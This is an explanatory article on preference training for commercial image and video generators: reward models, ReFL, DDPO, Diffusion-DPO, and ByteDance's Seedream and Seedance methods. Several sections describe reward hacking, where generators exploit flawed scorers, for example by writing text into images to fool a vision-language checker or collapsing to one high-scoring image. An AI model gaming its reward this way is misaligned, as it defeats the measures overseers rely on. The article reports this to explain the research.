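# How commercial image and video generation companies train their models on human preferences

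## How image and video generators are trained, and where human preferences come in

Image and video generators are neural networks that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture or a clip. Most also accept reference pictures and can edit existing pictures or clips. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

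Companies train an image or video generator in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large collection of captioned images or videos what pictures look like and which words go with them. *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), defines post-training as everything that changes the model's behaviour afterwards without retraining it from scratch. Human preferences enter mostly in post-training. People compare or score outputs, and the company trains the model toward the kind of output they favoured. This is preference optimization, which much of the industry calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a term from language models. Despite that name, a second model that imitates people's judgements usually does the scoring during training.

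### Flow matching

Most generators with a published design are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. Flow matching is the simpler of the two to write down. Take a training image x₀ and a sample of random noise ε of the same size, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

At t = 0 the mix is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, each value moves along a straight line at the constant rate ε − x₀, the velocity. The network receives the mix xₜ, the number t and the prompt c, and its task is to predict that velocity. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the loss for Alibaba's image model as the squared error, averaged over images, noise samples and values of t:

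L = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

For example, if the image value at some position is 0.8, the noise value is −0.4 and t is 0.25, then the mix is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mix recovers the image value, since 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

However, many different images could have produced the same mix, and the network cannot determine which one did. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of those images. When the mix is almost pure noise, that average is a blur of everything the prompt allows, so the model cannot produce a finished picture in one step.

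Sampling is therefore gradual. The program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves a short distance Δ against it (the new value is xₜ − Δ v), and repeats until t reaches 0. This procedure solves an ordinary differential equation. It is deterministic, so the same noise and prompt always yield the same picture. Xu and colleagues used 40 steps when they generated images for reinforcement learning. They observe that the high-noise steps determine layout and overall structure, which leaves texture and fine detail to the later steps.

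In practice, x₀ is usually a latent representation, a smaller array that an encoder produces by compressing the picture. The network works on that array, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Video encoders compress time as well as space. Li and colleagues note that compression makes large-scale video generation practical, but it also makes fine timing less accessible to the network and precise control of motion harder in post-training.

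### Classifier-free guidance

A model that samples exactly as described tends to follow its prompt loosely. Nearly all systems correct this with classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced. During training the developers blank out the prompt for a share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict velocities both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step the program computes both and exaggerates the difference:

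guided v = v(no prompt) + w × [ v(prompt) − v(no prompt) ]

With w = 1, the result is the network's ordinary prediction with the prompt. If the network predicts −0.5 without the prompt and −0.8 with it, a weight of 4 gives −0.5 + 4 × (−0.3) = −1.7, well beyond either prediction. Higher weights make images follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety, and very high weights produce harsh, oversaturated pictures. The flow-matching loss doesn't contain w, so developers have to choose it by looking at finished images or measuring their quality.

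Guidance also doubles the computation, so a 40-step sample needs 80 passes through the network. Models nevertheless come to depend on it. When Xu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with guidance switched off throughout, their model gradually lost the ability to render particular styles and well-known faces. They attribute the loss to the base model's reliance on guidance to express what it learned in pre-training.

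### The stages of production training

A commercial model normally goes through several rounds of training, each on less data than the one before. Pre-training uses the broadest and noisiest data, often starting at low resolution because that takes less compute. Continued training keeps the same loss but uses cleaner data and higher resolution, and adds tasks such as editing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also keeps this loss, but trains the model on a small set of examples that people have chosen for their quality.

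Preference optimization comes next and trains the model on its own outputs. Li and colleagues call fine-tuning on good examples implicit alignment, because nobody checks whether an output meets the goal. They call preference and reward methods explicit, because these optimize a judgement of the output. The main techniques differ in how they use that judgement. Reward feedback learning (ReFL) passes the gradient of a score directly back into the generator, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes several outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

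Another component, distillation, trains a student model to match a slower teacher, typically in far fewer sampling steps. It can also build guidance into the student, which removes the need for a second pass. Speed has commercial value, and OpenAI advertises that the Flare version of its newest image model can return a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds.

When a customer uses the product, a language model often rewrites the prompt before the generator receives it. Users type only a few words, but developers train generators on long, detailed captions, so the language model expands the request to match. According to the finance portal 东方财富网's *AI影视火爆 可灵Kling 4.0重磅发布* (2026), Kuaishou's video model Kling 4.0 accepts up to 8,000 tokens of text and extends and supplements prompts as a film director would. Rewriting can change what people think of a product even if the generator stays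 the same, which makes models harder to compare.

### Why the denoising loss misses what people like

The flow-matching loss works well for teaching a model what pictures look like, but it is a poor guide to which of two pictures a person would prefer. Xu and colleagues write that it does not directly capture harmony of composition, texture, faithfulness to the prompt, or coherence of style.

Averaging is part of the problem, because every value in the array counts equally. A slight error in the brightness of a large wall can add more to the average error than a sixth finger, which occupies very little of the picture, even though viewers care more about the finger. The data are also a problem. A network that fitted its training set perfectly would reproduce dull snapshots and clumsy compositions as often as they occur there, and Li and colleagues point out that web data rarely reflect consistent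 aesthetic preferences or fine physical constraints.

Training also differs from use. The loss is computed on a real image with noise mixed in, at one value of t. When generating, the model takes dozens of steps, each starting from the result of the last, so errors compound. No term in the loss measures the finished picture. Supervised fine-tuning supplies better examples but keeps the same loss, so this mismatch and the equal weighting of every value remain.

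All of this is harder for video. Small errors in single frames accumulate into faults that a short clip would not reveal. Stability also conflicts with interesting motion, since a clip in which almost nothing moves is stable but dull. Labels for motion and timing are scarce and expensive, so developers use learned evaluators, though Li and colleagues warn that these may introduce their own biases.

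### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is trained on human judgements to score images or videos. It is now usually a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. The scores let a company apply human preferences to millions of outputs without anyone looking at them.

The judgements often come as pairs: two images for the same prompt, and an annotator's choice between them. To turn choices into scores, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each image has a positive strength, and the chance that an annotator picks image A over image B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. An image three times as strong as its rival then wins three times in four. Writing each strength as e raised to a score R, so that R can be any number, gives

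P(A over B) = e^R(A) / ( e^R(A) + e^R(B) )

Dividing top and bottom by e^R(A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)) ) = σ( R(A) − R(B) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted preference for A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same, because only differences matter.

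Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the quantity into a loss:

L = − sum over pairs of log σ( R(winner) − R(loser) )

In the example, the loss for the pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The correction to the scores is almost three times as strong when the annotator chose B.

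When 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, the best fit under this construction gives A a score about 0.4 higher than B's, which accurately reflects the disagreement. But a generator trained to raise the score still moves toward A. A modest majority can therefore set the style for everyone, unless some other part of the training preserves variety.

Preference data also reflects the instructions given to annotators. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank pairs by a strict order of priorities, with consistency between image and text first, then structural distortion, then texture, and aesthetic appeal last. They also tried absolute scores on a five-point scale, training the reward model to predict the score, and this produced better images than training on pairs.

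### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

A reward model only approximates human preferences, and it is most reliable on images similar to those that annotators judged. Preference optimization pushes the generator toward whatever raises the score, including images unlike any in that set. For example, if annotators mildly preferred sharp pictures, the reward model may have learned to score sharper images higher without learning when an image is too sharp. Training the generator on that score will then make it sharpen everything. Raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward, without producing better images or videos, is called reward hacking.

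When Xu and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning objective at all 40 sampling steps, the model began to exploit its rewards and the images degraded within a few iterations. Training on a subset of the steps, mainly the noisy early ones, slowed the process. They could not have detected the problem from the score alone, because the score also rises when training succeeds.

The standard guard is the KL penalty, a term in the loss that punishes the model for moving far from its starting point. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For flow-matching models the penalty takes a simple form. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and compare its predicted velocity u with that of the model in training:

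KL penalty = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − u(xₜ, t, c) ‖²

Xu and colleagues give this version in their account of DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that reweights the ordinary denoising loss by each output's relative reward. The developers multiply the penalty by a weight and add it to the rest of the loss. A large weight keeps the model from changing much, so it learns little about preferences, while a small one lets it drift into regions where the reward is wrong. No weight solves this problem, because the penalty measures only distance and so penalizes a real improvement as much as an exploit of the same size.

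### Elo ratings

Whether preference training has worked is in the end a question for people, and the most common public answer is an Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. For generators, a website known as an arena shows users two anonymous outputs for the same prompt, the users vote, and the votes become ratings. The gap d between two models predicts how often the higher-rated one wins:

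P(win) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with one unit of reward difference equal to about 174 Elo points.

Xu and colleagues report that preference training raised their model's text-to-image rating from 1115 to 1193. This 78-point gain implies that voters would prefer the trained version to its predecessor in about 61 of 100 comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−78/400)) is about 0.61.

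Ratings are meaningful only within one arena and one set of competitors. Runway (2025) launched its video model Gen-4.5 with 1,247 points on the text-to-video ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that score can't be compared with Alibaba's 1,193 for still images.

### The main providers in December 2026

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its image model Seedream 5.5 on November 9, with a Pro version to follow, according to the news site 凤凰网's *字节发布Seedream 5.5图像模型* (2026). ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced the company's current video model, Seedance 2.5, on July 31. Its successor, Seedance 3.0, may be released in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), but that date comes from a filmmaker's social media post and ByteDance has not confirmed it.

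Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, launched the Kling 4.0 video model on October 15 and the Kling Image 4.0 model on November 17, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou launches Kling Image 4.0 with native 8K generation* (2026). Alibaba has the Qwen-Image-2.0 family for images and launched Wan3.0 for video on August 24, according to 第一财经's *阿里视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026). Alibaba's June 2026 comparison of image models included Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. Alibaba and Tencent, though they have their own models, both invested in Kling in July, according to 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also sells video models, and Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) listed its H3 Image on November 20.

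Among American companies, OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.6 on November 4. It has closed its Sora video project, and 杨 reports that some of the demand moved to Chinese platforms. Google offers Nano Banana for images, and ByteDance included version 2.1 among the rivals in its November tests. For video, Google offers Gemini Omni and Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1. Runway still presents Gen-4.5 as its most advanced video model. It also resells competitors' models, including Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which it added on November 10, and Ideogram 4.6, which it added on November 19. Midjourney sells models under its own name, Adobe sells Firefly, and xAI offers Grok Imagine. Black Forest Labs, a German company, makes FLUX 2 Pro and FLUX 2 Max, which Alibaba included in its June comparison.

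## The first methods and products, 2023 to 2024

The basic ways of training an image generator on preferences date from 2023. Between April and November, research groups published the first large public preference datasets, scorers trained on them, and three kinds of training method. They tested nearly all of this on Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download and retrain. Most tests used version 1.4, which is very weak by today's standards. Companies have since replaced most of the components, but current methods are still variations on the 2023 methods.

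### Public datasets and scorers

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described the first general-purpose reward model for generated images. The researchers took real users' prompts, with four to nine images for each, from DiffusionDB, a public collection. Trained annotators rated every image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked each prompt's images from best to worst. Two months of work produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The researchers built the reward model by adding a small network to BLIP, an older model that relates images to captions, and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

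*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the pictures. Its web application showed users two images for a prompt they had written. The user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. The researchers used 583,747 of these choices to train their scorer, PickScore, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

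For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues employed 57 contractors to rank images from nine generators and some real photographs. They first had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts, because users had filled them with style words (about 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski). Their dataset, HPD v2, holds 798,090 choices among 433,760 images. The abstract gives the second figure as a number of pairs, but the group sizes they report add up to that many single images. Their scorer, HPSv2, is also a fine-tuned CLIP.

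Wu and colleagues compared the scorers on two of the test sets, and Kirstain and colleagues did so on the third. The percentages show how often each scorer agreed with a human choice:

| Scorer | ImageReward test | HPD v2 test | Pick-a-Pic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1% | 65.1% | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
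| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 83.3% | not tested |
| One person predicting another | 65.3% | 78.1% | 68.0% |

HPSv2 scores 83.3% on one test but 65.7% on the ImageReward test, mainly because the image pairs differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65% when they compared versions 2.0 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion. All the images in the ImageReward test came from Stable Diffusion. Preference optimization usually requires a scorer to rank several images from the same generator, so the 65.7% score is a better guide to how HPSv2 will perform in that role.

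Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore's accuracy superhuman, but the humans they compared it with were their own friends and colleagues, who judged images for other people's prompts without knowing what those people had in mind. The test also gives half a point when either the prediction or the user's label is a tie, but not both, so random guessing scores 56.8% rather than 50%.

Vision-language models have since become the usual basis of reward models, and the old scorers are now used mainly in research. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning method Flow-GRPO uses PickScore and that DanceGRPO uses a later version of HPSv2. Researchers also still use the datasets. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users to study how to learn one person's taste, and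 *FestDPO* (2026) uses a second version of the dataset with 851,293 pairs. But the images in that version come from Stable Diffusion models of 2023 and earlier, so the choices reveal little about the faults of current generators.

### Passing reward gradients into the generator

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can compute how a small change in any pixel would change the score. The chain rule extends that calculation back through the decoder and the sampling steps to the generator's weights. Training can then adjust the weights to raise the score. However, differentiating through 40 or 50 passes of a large network takes a great deal of memory.

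Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu, Liu and colleagues introduced together with their scorer, backpropagates through only one step of the sampler. It starts from noise and runs the sampler without tracking gradients. At a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, it turns gradient tracking on, makes one more prediction and uses it to estimate the finished picture directly. The reward model scores this estimate, and the gradient passes back through that prediction to the weights.

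The researchers chose this window because image estimates from the first 15 steps all score badly, and good and bad pictures get distinguishable scores only after about step 30. To slow overfitting, they mixed in ordinary denoising training on real images. In a human evaluation on 466 real prompts, the tuned model beat Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons. They also tried RAFT, which generates images, keeps those that the reward model scores highest and fine-tunes on them. RAFT won 49.9% of comparisons after one round and 21.0% after three.

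*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced DRaFT, a method that runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished picture. It can pass the gradient of that score back through all 50 sampling steps. DRaFT saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

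Training worked better when gradients passed back through only the last steps instead of the full chain. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the average score rose from 0.270 for the original model to 0.303 with gradients through all 50 steps, 0.343 with the last ten steps, and 0.347 with the last step alone. They attributed the difference to gradients growing very large as they pass back through many steps. Their best variant, DRaFT-LV, repeats the last step by adding a little noise to the finished image and having the network remove it, then sums the reward gradients over two such repetitions. This doubled the speed of learning for about 10% more computation.

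These results conflict with those of Xu, Liu and colleagues, who found training on the last step alone very unstable. Neither paper establishes why the results differ, but Clark and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices, which may have made their runs more stable. They also found that training on the last step changes the whole sampling process, since the LoRA matrices had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps before the pictures changed much.

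The method works with any reward that has a usable gradient. Clark and colleagues tuned one model to avoid images that a classifier scored as sexual. The prompt "swimsuit" then produced swimsuits laid flat, whereas the original model had mostly shown people wearing them. Companies later used reward gradients to train commercial products, most visibly ByteDance in 2025.

### Policy gradients over denoising steps

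Some rewards have no gradient, such as the size of a compressed file or the output of an outside program. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which can use these rewards because it treats sampling as a series of decisions and needs only the reward's value. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy picture xₜ as input, and its action is to produce the slightly cleaner picture xₜ₋₁. Only the final picture receives a reward r.

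It requires a sampler with randomness in it. The network's output sets the mean μ of a normal distribution with a fixed variance s², and the sampler draws the next picture from that distribution. The probability of each step is then easy to compute:

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖ xₜ₋₁ − μ(xₜ, t, c) ‖² / 2s² + constant

A standard result from reinforcement learning gives the gradient of the average reward:

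gradient = average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

If a finished picture scored well, training makes every step that led to it more probable. Suppose the mean for some value was 0.50 and the sampler drew 0.53. If the picture scored well, the update moves the mean toward 0.53, and if it scored badly, the update moves the mean away from 0.53. The formula doesn't show which of the 50 steps were responsible for the result, so the method needs many samples to average out the noise.

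Black and colleagues generated 256 pictures per round. They compared each picture's reward with a running average for the same prompt, so that pictures from easy prompts would not always count as successes. They updated the model four times per round, correcting for how it had changed since it generated the pictures, and clipped this correction to a very narrow range to keep the updates small.

With a reward from LLaVA, an early vision-language model, DDPO improved how well pictures matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The original model had never succeeded with that prompt, so it could only have learned it from related prompts. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although no one had requested that style. However, ignoring a gradient when one is available makes training much slower. Clark and colleagues raised a standard aesthetic score more than 200 times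 faster with DRaFT, which uses the gradient, than with DDPO.

*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) lists DDPO among the first works to treat denoising as a decision process. DDPO has since been replaced by GRPO, which treats denoising the same way, but each image is scored relative to others generated from the same prompt.

### Diffusion-DPO

Both approaches need a reward model and fresh samples throughout training. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, gives these requirements and the instability of reinforcement learning as reasons for a more direct method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models, removes the separate reward model. Wallace and colleagues at Salesforce adapted it to image generators in November 2023 as Diffusion-DPO.

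The derivation starts from the usual goal of a high reward with a KL penalty. For a prompt c, we look for the distribution of pictures π that maximizes

average of r(x, c) − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π_ref is the model before preference training and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the reward:

π*(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) × e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

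Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into

−β × KL( π ‖ π* ) + β log Z(c)

The second term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is π = π*. Solving the definition for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β log [ π*(x | c) / π_ref(x | c) ] + β log Z(c)

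Nobody can compute Z(c), because it sums over every possible picture. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both pictures share the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

L = −log σ( β log [ π_θ(winner) / π_ref(winner) ] − β log [ π_θ(loser) / π_ref(loser) ] )

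This loss can be computed directly for a language model, because the probability of a text is a product of the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless denoising paths, and adding up their probabilities is impossible in practice. Wallace and colleagues therefore wrote the loss for whole paths, which places an average over paths and steps inside the function −log σ. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss, which training can lower using one random step at a time.

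Two approximations remain. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, sampling the denoising paths that lead to a given picture is intractable. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the picture instead, as in ordinary training. (A variant called D3PO takes the noisy pictures from the model's own sampling.) Ordinary denoising errors then stand in for the probabilities of the steps. Stable Diffusion models of that time predicted the noise ε instead of the velocity, so for each picture we can define the change in error since training began:

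D = ‖ ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) ‖² − ‖ ε − ε_ref(xₜ, t, c) ‖²

The final loss, in the form given in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), is

L = −log σ( −β T ω × [ D(winner) − D(loser) ] )

where T is the number of steps and ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the error then falls by 0.02 on the winner and rises by 0.01 on the loser. The difference is −0.03, and if βTω is 20, the loss drops to −log σ(0.6), or about 0.44.

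Training takes little compute, because each pair needs only two passes through the model and two through the frozen copy, and no pictures have to be generated. A weakness of the formula is that it can give the same loss when the model has become worse at both pictures. If the error rises by 0.01 on the winner and 0.04 on the loser, the difference is again −0.03 and the loss is again 0.44.

Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, on Pick-a-Pic, and people preferred its images to those of the original model. The method is still in use; *FestDPO*, for example, adapts it to generators that need only a few sampling steps.

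### What companies disclosed by the end of 2024

Stability AI's March 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 gives the clearest account of preference optimization in a product. The company applied Diffusion-DPO to models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. This final adjustment was much shorter than pre-training and trained only LoRA matrices, for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. The company reported more attractive images with better spelling.

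Meta used a different technique, curated fine-tuning. It pre-trained Emu, its image model of September 2023, on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand images that people had selected for exceptional visual quality. Judges preferred the tuned model to the pre-trained one for visual appeal in 82.9% of comparisons. Meta also fine-tuned Movie Gen, its video model of October 2024, on a small set of hand-picked videos, and averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions.

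Human taste shaped both Meta models only through the choice of fine-tuning examples, which Li and colleagues call implicit alignment. Emu improved substantially from good examples without any reward, so a large gain from post-training is not in itself evidence of preference optimization. Companies still fine-tune on curated examples just before preference optimization.

Midjourney had perhaps the most direct access to preferences, because it asked its customers to choose between pairs of images on its website. When it launched personalization in June 2024, it told users that the model normally uses the community's combined preferences to fill in whatever a prompt leaves open. Users who had rated about 200 pairs could shift the model toward their own taste instead. But Midjourney did not publish its training method, so outsiders could not tell whether it used the ratings to train a reward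 model, to select data for fine-tuning, or both.

### Early warnings

The researchers who developed these methods also reported how the methods fail. On 45 animal prompts, Clark and colleagues saw pictures improve at first and then collapse into near copies of one high-scoring image. Each reward also gave pictures a distinct style. Training on HPSv2 made them more colourful and less photographic, and models tuned on preferences sometimes added rich detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Part of the bias was already in the scorers, since Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored the prettier picture higher than the one that matched the prompt.

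Some of the measured progress was also specific to the scorer. Training on HPSv2 through the last step raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, but the same training on PickScore, another measure of human preference, raised the HPSv2 score by only 0.018. Clark and colleagues describe this as fairly good transfer, although the gain was less than a quarter as large.

They tried several remedies. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units did not prevent the collapse, and a bonus for variety produced overly stylized pictures. Scaling down the LoRA matrices after training, which moves the model part of the way back to its original state, worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. However, they compared these three methods using scores from a second reward model, not human ratings.

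Black and colleagues found cruder exploits. When they rewarded large file sizes, the model eventually produced pure noise. When they asked for a certain number of animals and had LLaVA check the result, the model learned to write the number into the picture, and put "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. They knew of no general remedy, so they inspected the saved versions of each model and took their example pictures from the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

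## ByteDance builds several reward models into its products, 2025

In 2025 ByteDance published technical reports on several commercial image and video models, which described preference training in much more detail than Stability AI, Meta or Midjourney had. The early reports describe versions of reward feedback learning (ReFL), which passes the gradient of a score into the generator through a single late sampling step. The algorithm changed little during the year, but the reward models grew from CLIP networks to vision-language models (VLMs) with 26 billion parameters.

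### Three reward models for Seedream 2.0

ByteDance added its image model Seedream 2.0 to the apps Doubao and Dreamina in early December 2024, and described the training three months later in *Seedream 2.0* (2025). The developers thought rival models did one thing well at the expense of other qualities. Midjourney, for example, made attractive pictures but was weaker at following prompts and drawing correct structures. Their own supervised fine-tuning on a small set of artistic images similarly made the output more beautiful but less faithful to the prompt, and they rebalanced the data to limit the damage. They used preference training to improve several qualities together.

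ByteDance built the reward models from a version of CLIP that handles both Chinese and English. It fine-tuned CLIP until preferred images scored higher, and used CLIP's similarity score between picture and text as the reward, without the extra network that ImageReward had needed. One reward model rated how well a picture matched its prompt, and another rated its aesthetic appeal. A third rated lettering in the picture, and ByteDance used it only for prompts that involved text.

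The annotated images came from several generators and several versions of each, so that the reward models would not learn from the output of only one generator. The developers collected a million training prompts from captions and user requests and discarded the vague ones. They then used gradients to train the generator, along with the language model that encodes the prompt, to raise the reward scores. To keep training stable, they tuned the learning rate, chose the denoising step at which to compute the score, and kept a running average of the weights.

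A fixed reward model is a weak point of this method. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the problem to the fact that the generator keeps changing while the reward model doesn't, which lets the generator overfit to flaws in the score. ByteDance therefore worked in rounds. The developers trained the generator on the current reward models, had annotators compare the new generator's pictures, used those comparisons to train what they call a "bad-case-aware" reward model, and began again. If the generator had started to oversharpen its pictures, the new annotations would include some of them, and the next reward model could learn to score them lower.

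Each round requires new annotation, and the generator can still exploit the reward model within a round. The developers report that separate rounds were more stable and easier to control than updating the reward models continuously, but give no figures.

There is also little evidence that the whole procedure works. The developers' graphs show all the reward scores rising steadily, which would also happen if the generator were exploiting flaws in the reward models. In more than 500,000 comparisons, members of the public ranked Seedream 2.0 first among the models tested in both languages, but the finished product also had new data, a new text encoder and a prompt rewriter. The developers' account of preference training includes no human ratings of the same model with and without it.

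### Preference training around the generator

ByteDance also trained other components on preferences, including the language model that expands users' short prompts. For each user prompt, this model wrote several versions, and the image generator made a picture from each. The developers selected one good and one bad picture, judging by aesthetics and match to the prompt. The rewrites that produced those two pictures became the preferred and rejected examples for SimPO, a method related to direct preference optimization (DPO). A rewrite therefore counted as good if it led to a good picture, regardless of how it read. ByteDance credits the rewriter, including its earlier supervised training, with a 30% improvement in aesthetic quality and a 5% improvement in how well images match the text.

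The other component was a refiner, which enlarged pictures from 512 to 1,024 pixels and repaired small faults such as distorted faces. The developers collected images with rich texture, damaged copies of them at random, and trained a texture reward model on the pairs. They didn't need annotators to compare the pictures, because they knew which one in each pair was damaged. But the pairs included many pictures with too little texture and none with too much, so the reward model had no examples from which to learn to penalize excess texture.

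### A reward model that answers yes or no

Seedream 3.0 followed in April 2025. It could generate images at up to 2,048 pixels by itself, so ByteDance dropped the refiner. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a larger change for preference training, in which a VLM replaced CLIP as the reward model. ByteDance phrased the criteria as a question for the VLM and used the normalized probability of the answer "yes" as the reward.

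A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The simplest way to normalize is to ignore all words except "yes" and "no":

reward = P(yes) / ( P(yes) + P(no) )

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. It equals σ(z_yes − z_no), where z is the raw score from which the network computes each word's probability. This reward is as easy to differentiate as a CLIP similarity, so the gradient can still pass back through the picture into the generator.

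Most earlier VLM reward models turned the VLM's internal state into a number using a regression head, a small extra network that developers have to train from scratch. The "yes" format uses the VLM's existing output, and changing the criterion only requires changing the question. ByteDance tried reward models from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters and reported that larger ones performed better, again without giving figures.

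Seedream 3.0 topped the Artificial Analysis ranking with 1158 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o had 1157, and the margin of error was about five points either way, so voters had no measurable preference between the two.

### Annotating and rewarding video in Seedance 1.0

In June 2025 ByteDance applied the same approach to video. Its Seedance 1.0 model generates clips at 480p, and a refiner enlarges them to 720p or 1080p. ByteDance first fine-tuned separate copies of the model on hand-picked clips in different styles and kinds of motion, then merged the copies into one. It then trained the merged model on human preferences, using prompts from the training data and from users.

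*Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes an unusual rule for annotators. They chose the best and worst clips in a group on one dimension, such as motion, but the best clip also had to be at least as good as the worst on every other dimension. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog. Clip A has the most natural motion but no dog, while clip B has the stiffest motion but includes the dog. The rule excludes this pair. If annotators labelled many such pairs, a reward model might learn to associate good motion with emptier scenes, and the generator would then learn to leave things out.

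The rule also means that no pair in the data can show how much accuracy a viewer would give up for better motion, a choice viewers often face. Such trade-offs instead depend on how the developers weight the reward models, and ByteDance did not publish the weights.

There were again three reward models. The foundational one, a VLM, scored whether the clip matched the prompt and whether bodies and objects kept their structure. The motion reward model penalized artifacts and favoured larger, livelier movement. The aesthetic one, adapted from Seedream, scored only keyframes (single images from the clip), on the grounds that these largely determine how attractive a video looks. Because it didn't measure movement between keyframes, the aesthetic model alone would rate a frozen scene just as highly, which the motion reward helps to counteract.

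The developers trained the generator as in ReFL, adjusting it to maximize the combined score from all three reward models. As with Seedream 2.0, they alternated between training the generator and training new reward models.

ByteDance says this method was more efficient and effective than DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm from which DDPO derives) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The section on preference training gives no numbers and doesn't describe the comparisons, so readers can't check whether the other methods had equal computing time or equally careful tuning. A speed advantage is plausible, since Clark and colleagues had found reward gradients far faster than DDPO, but a method that raises the score faster may also start exploiting flaws in the score sooner.

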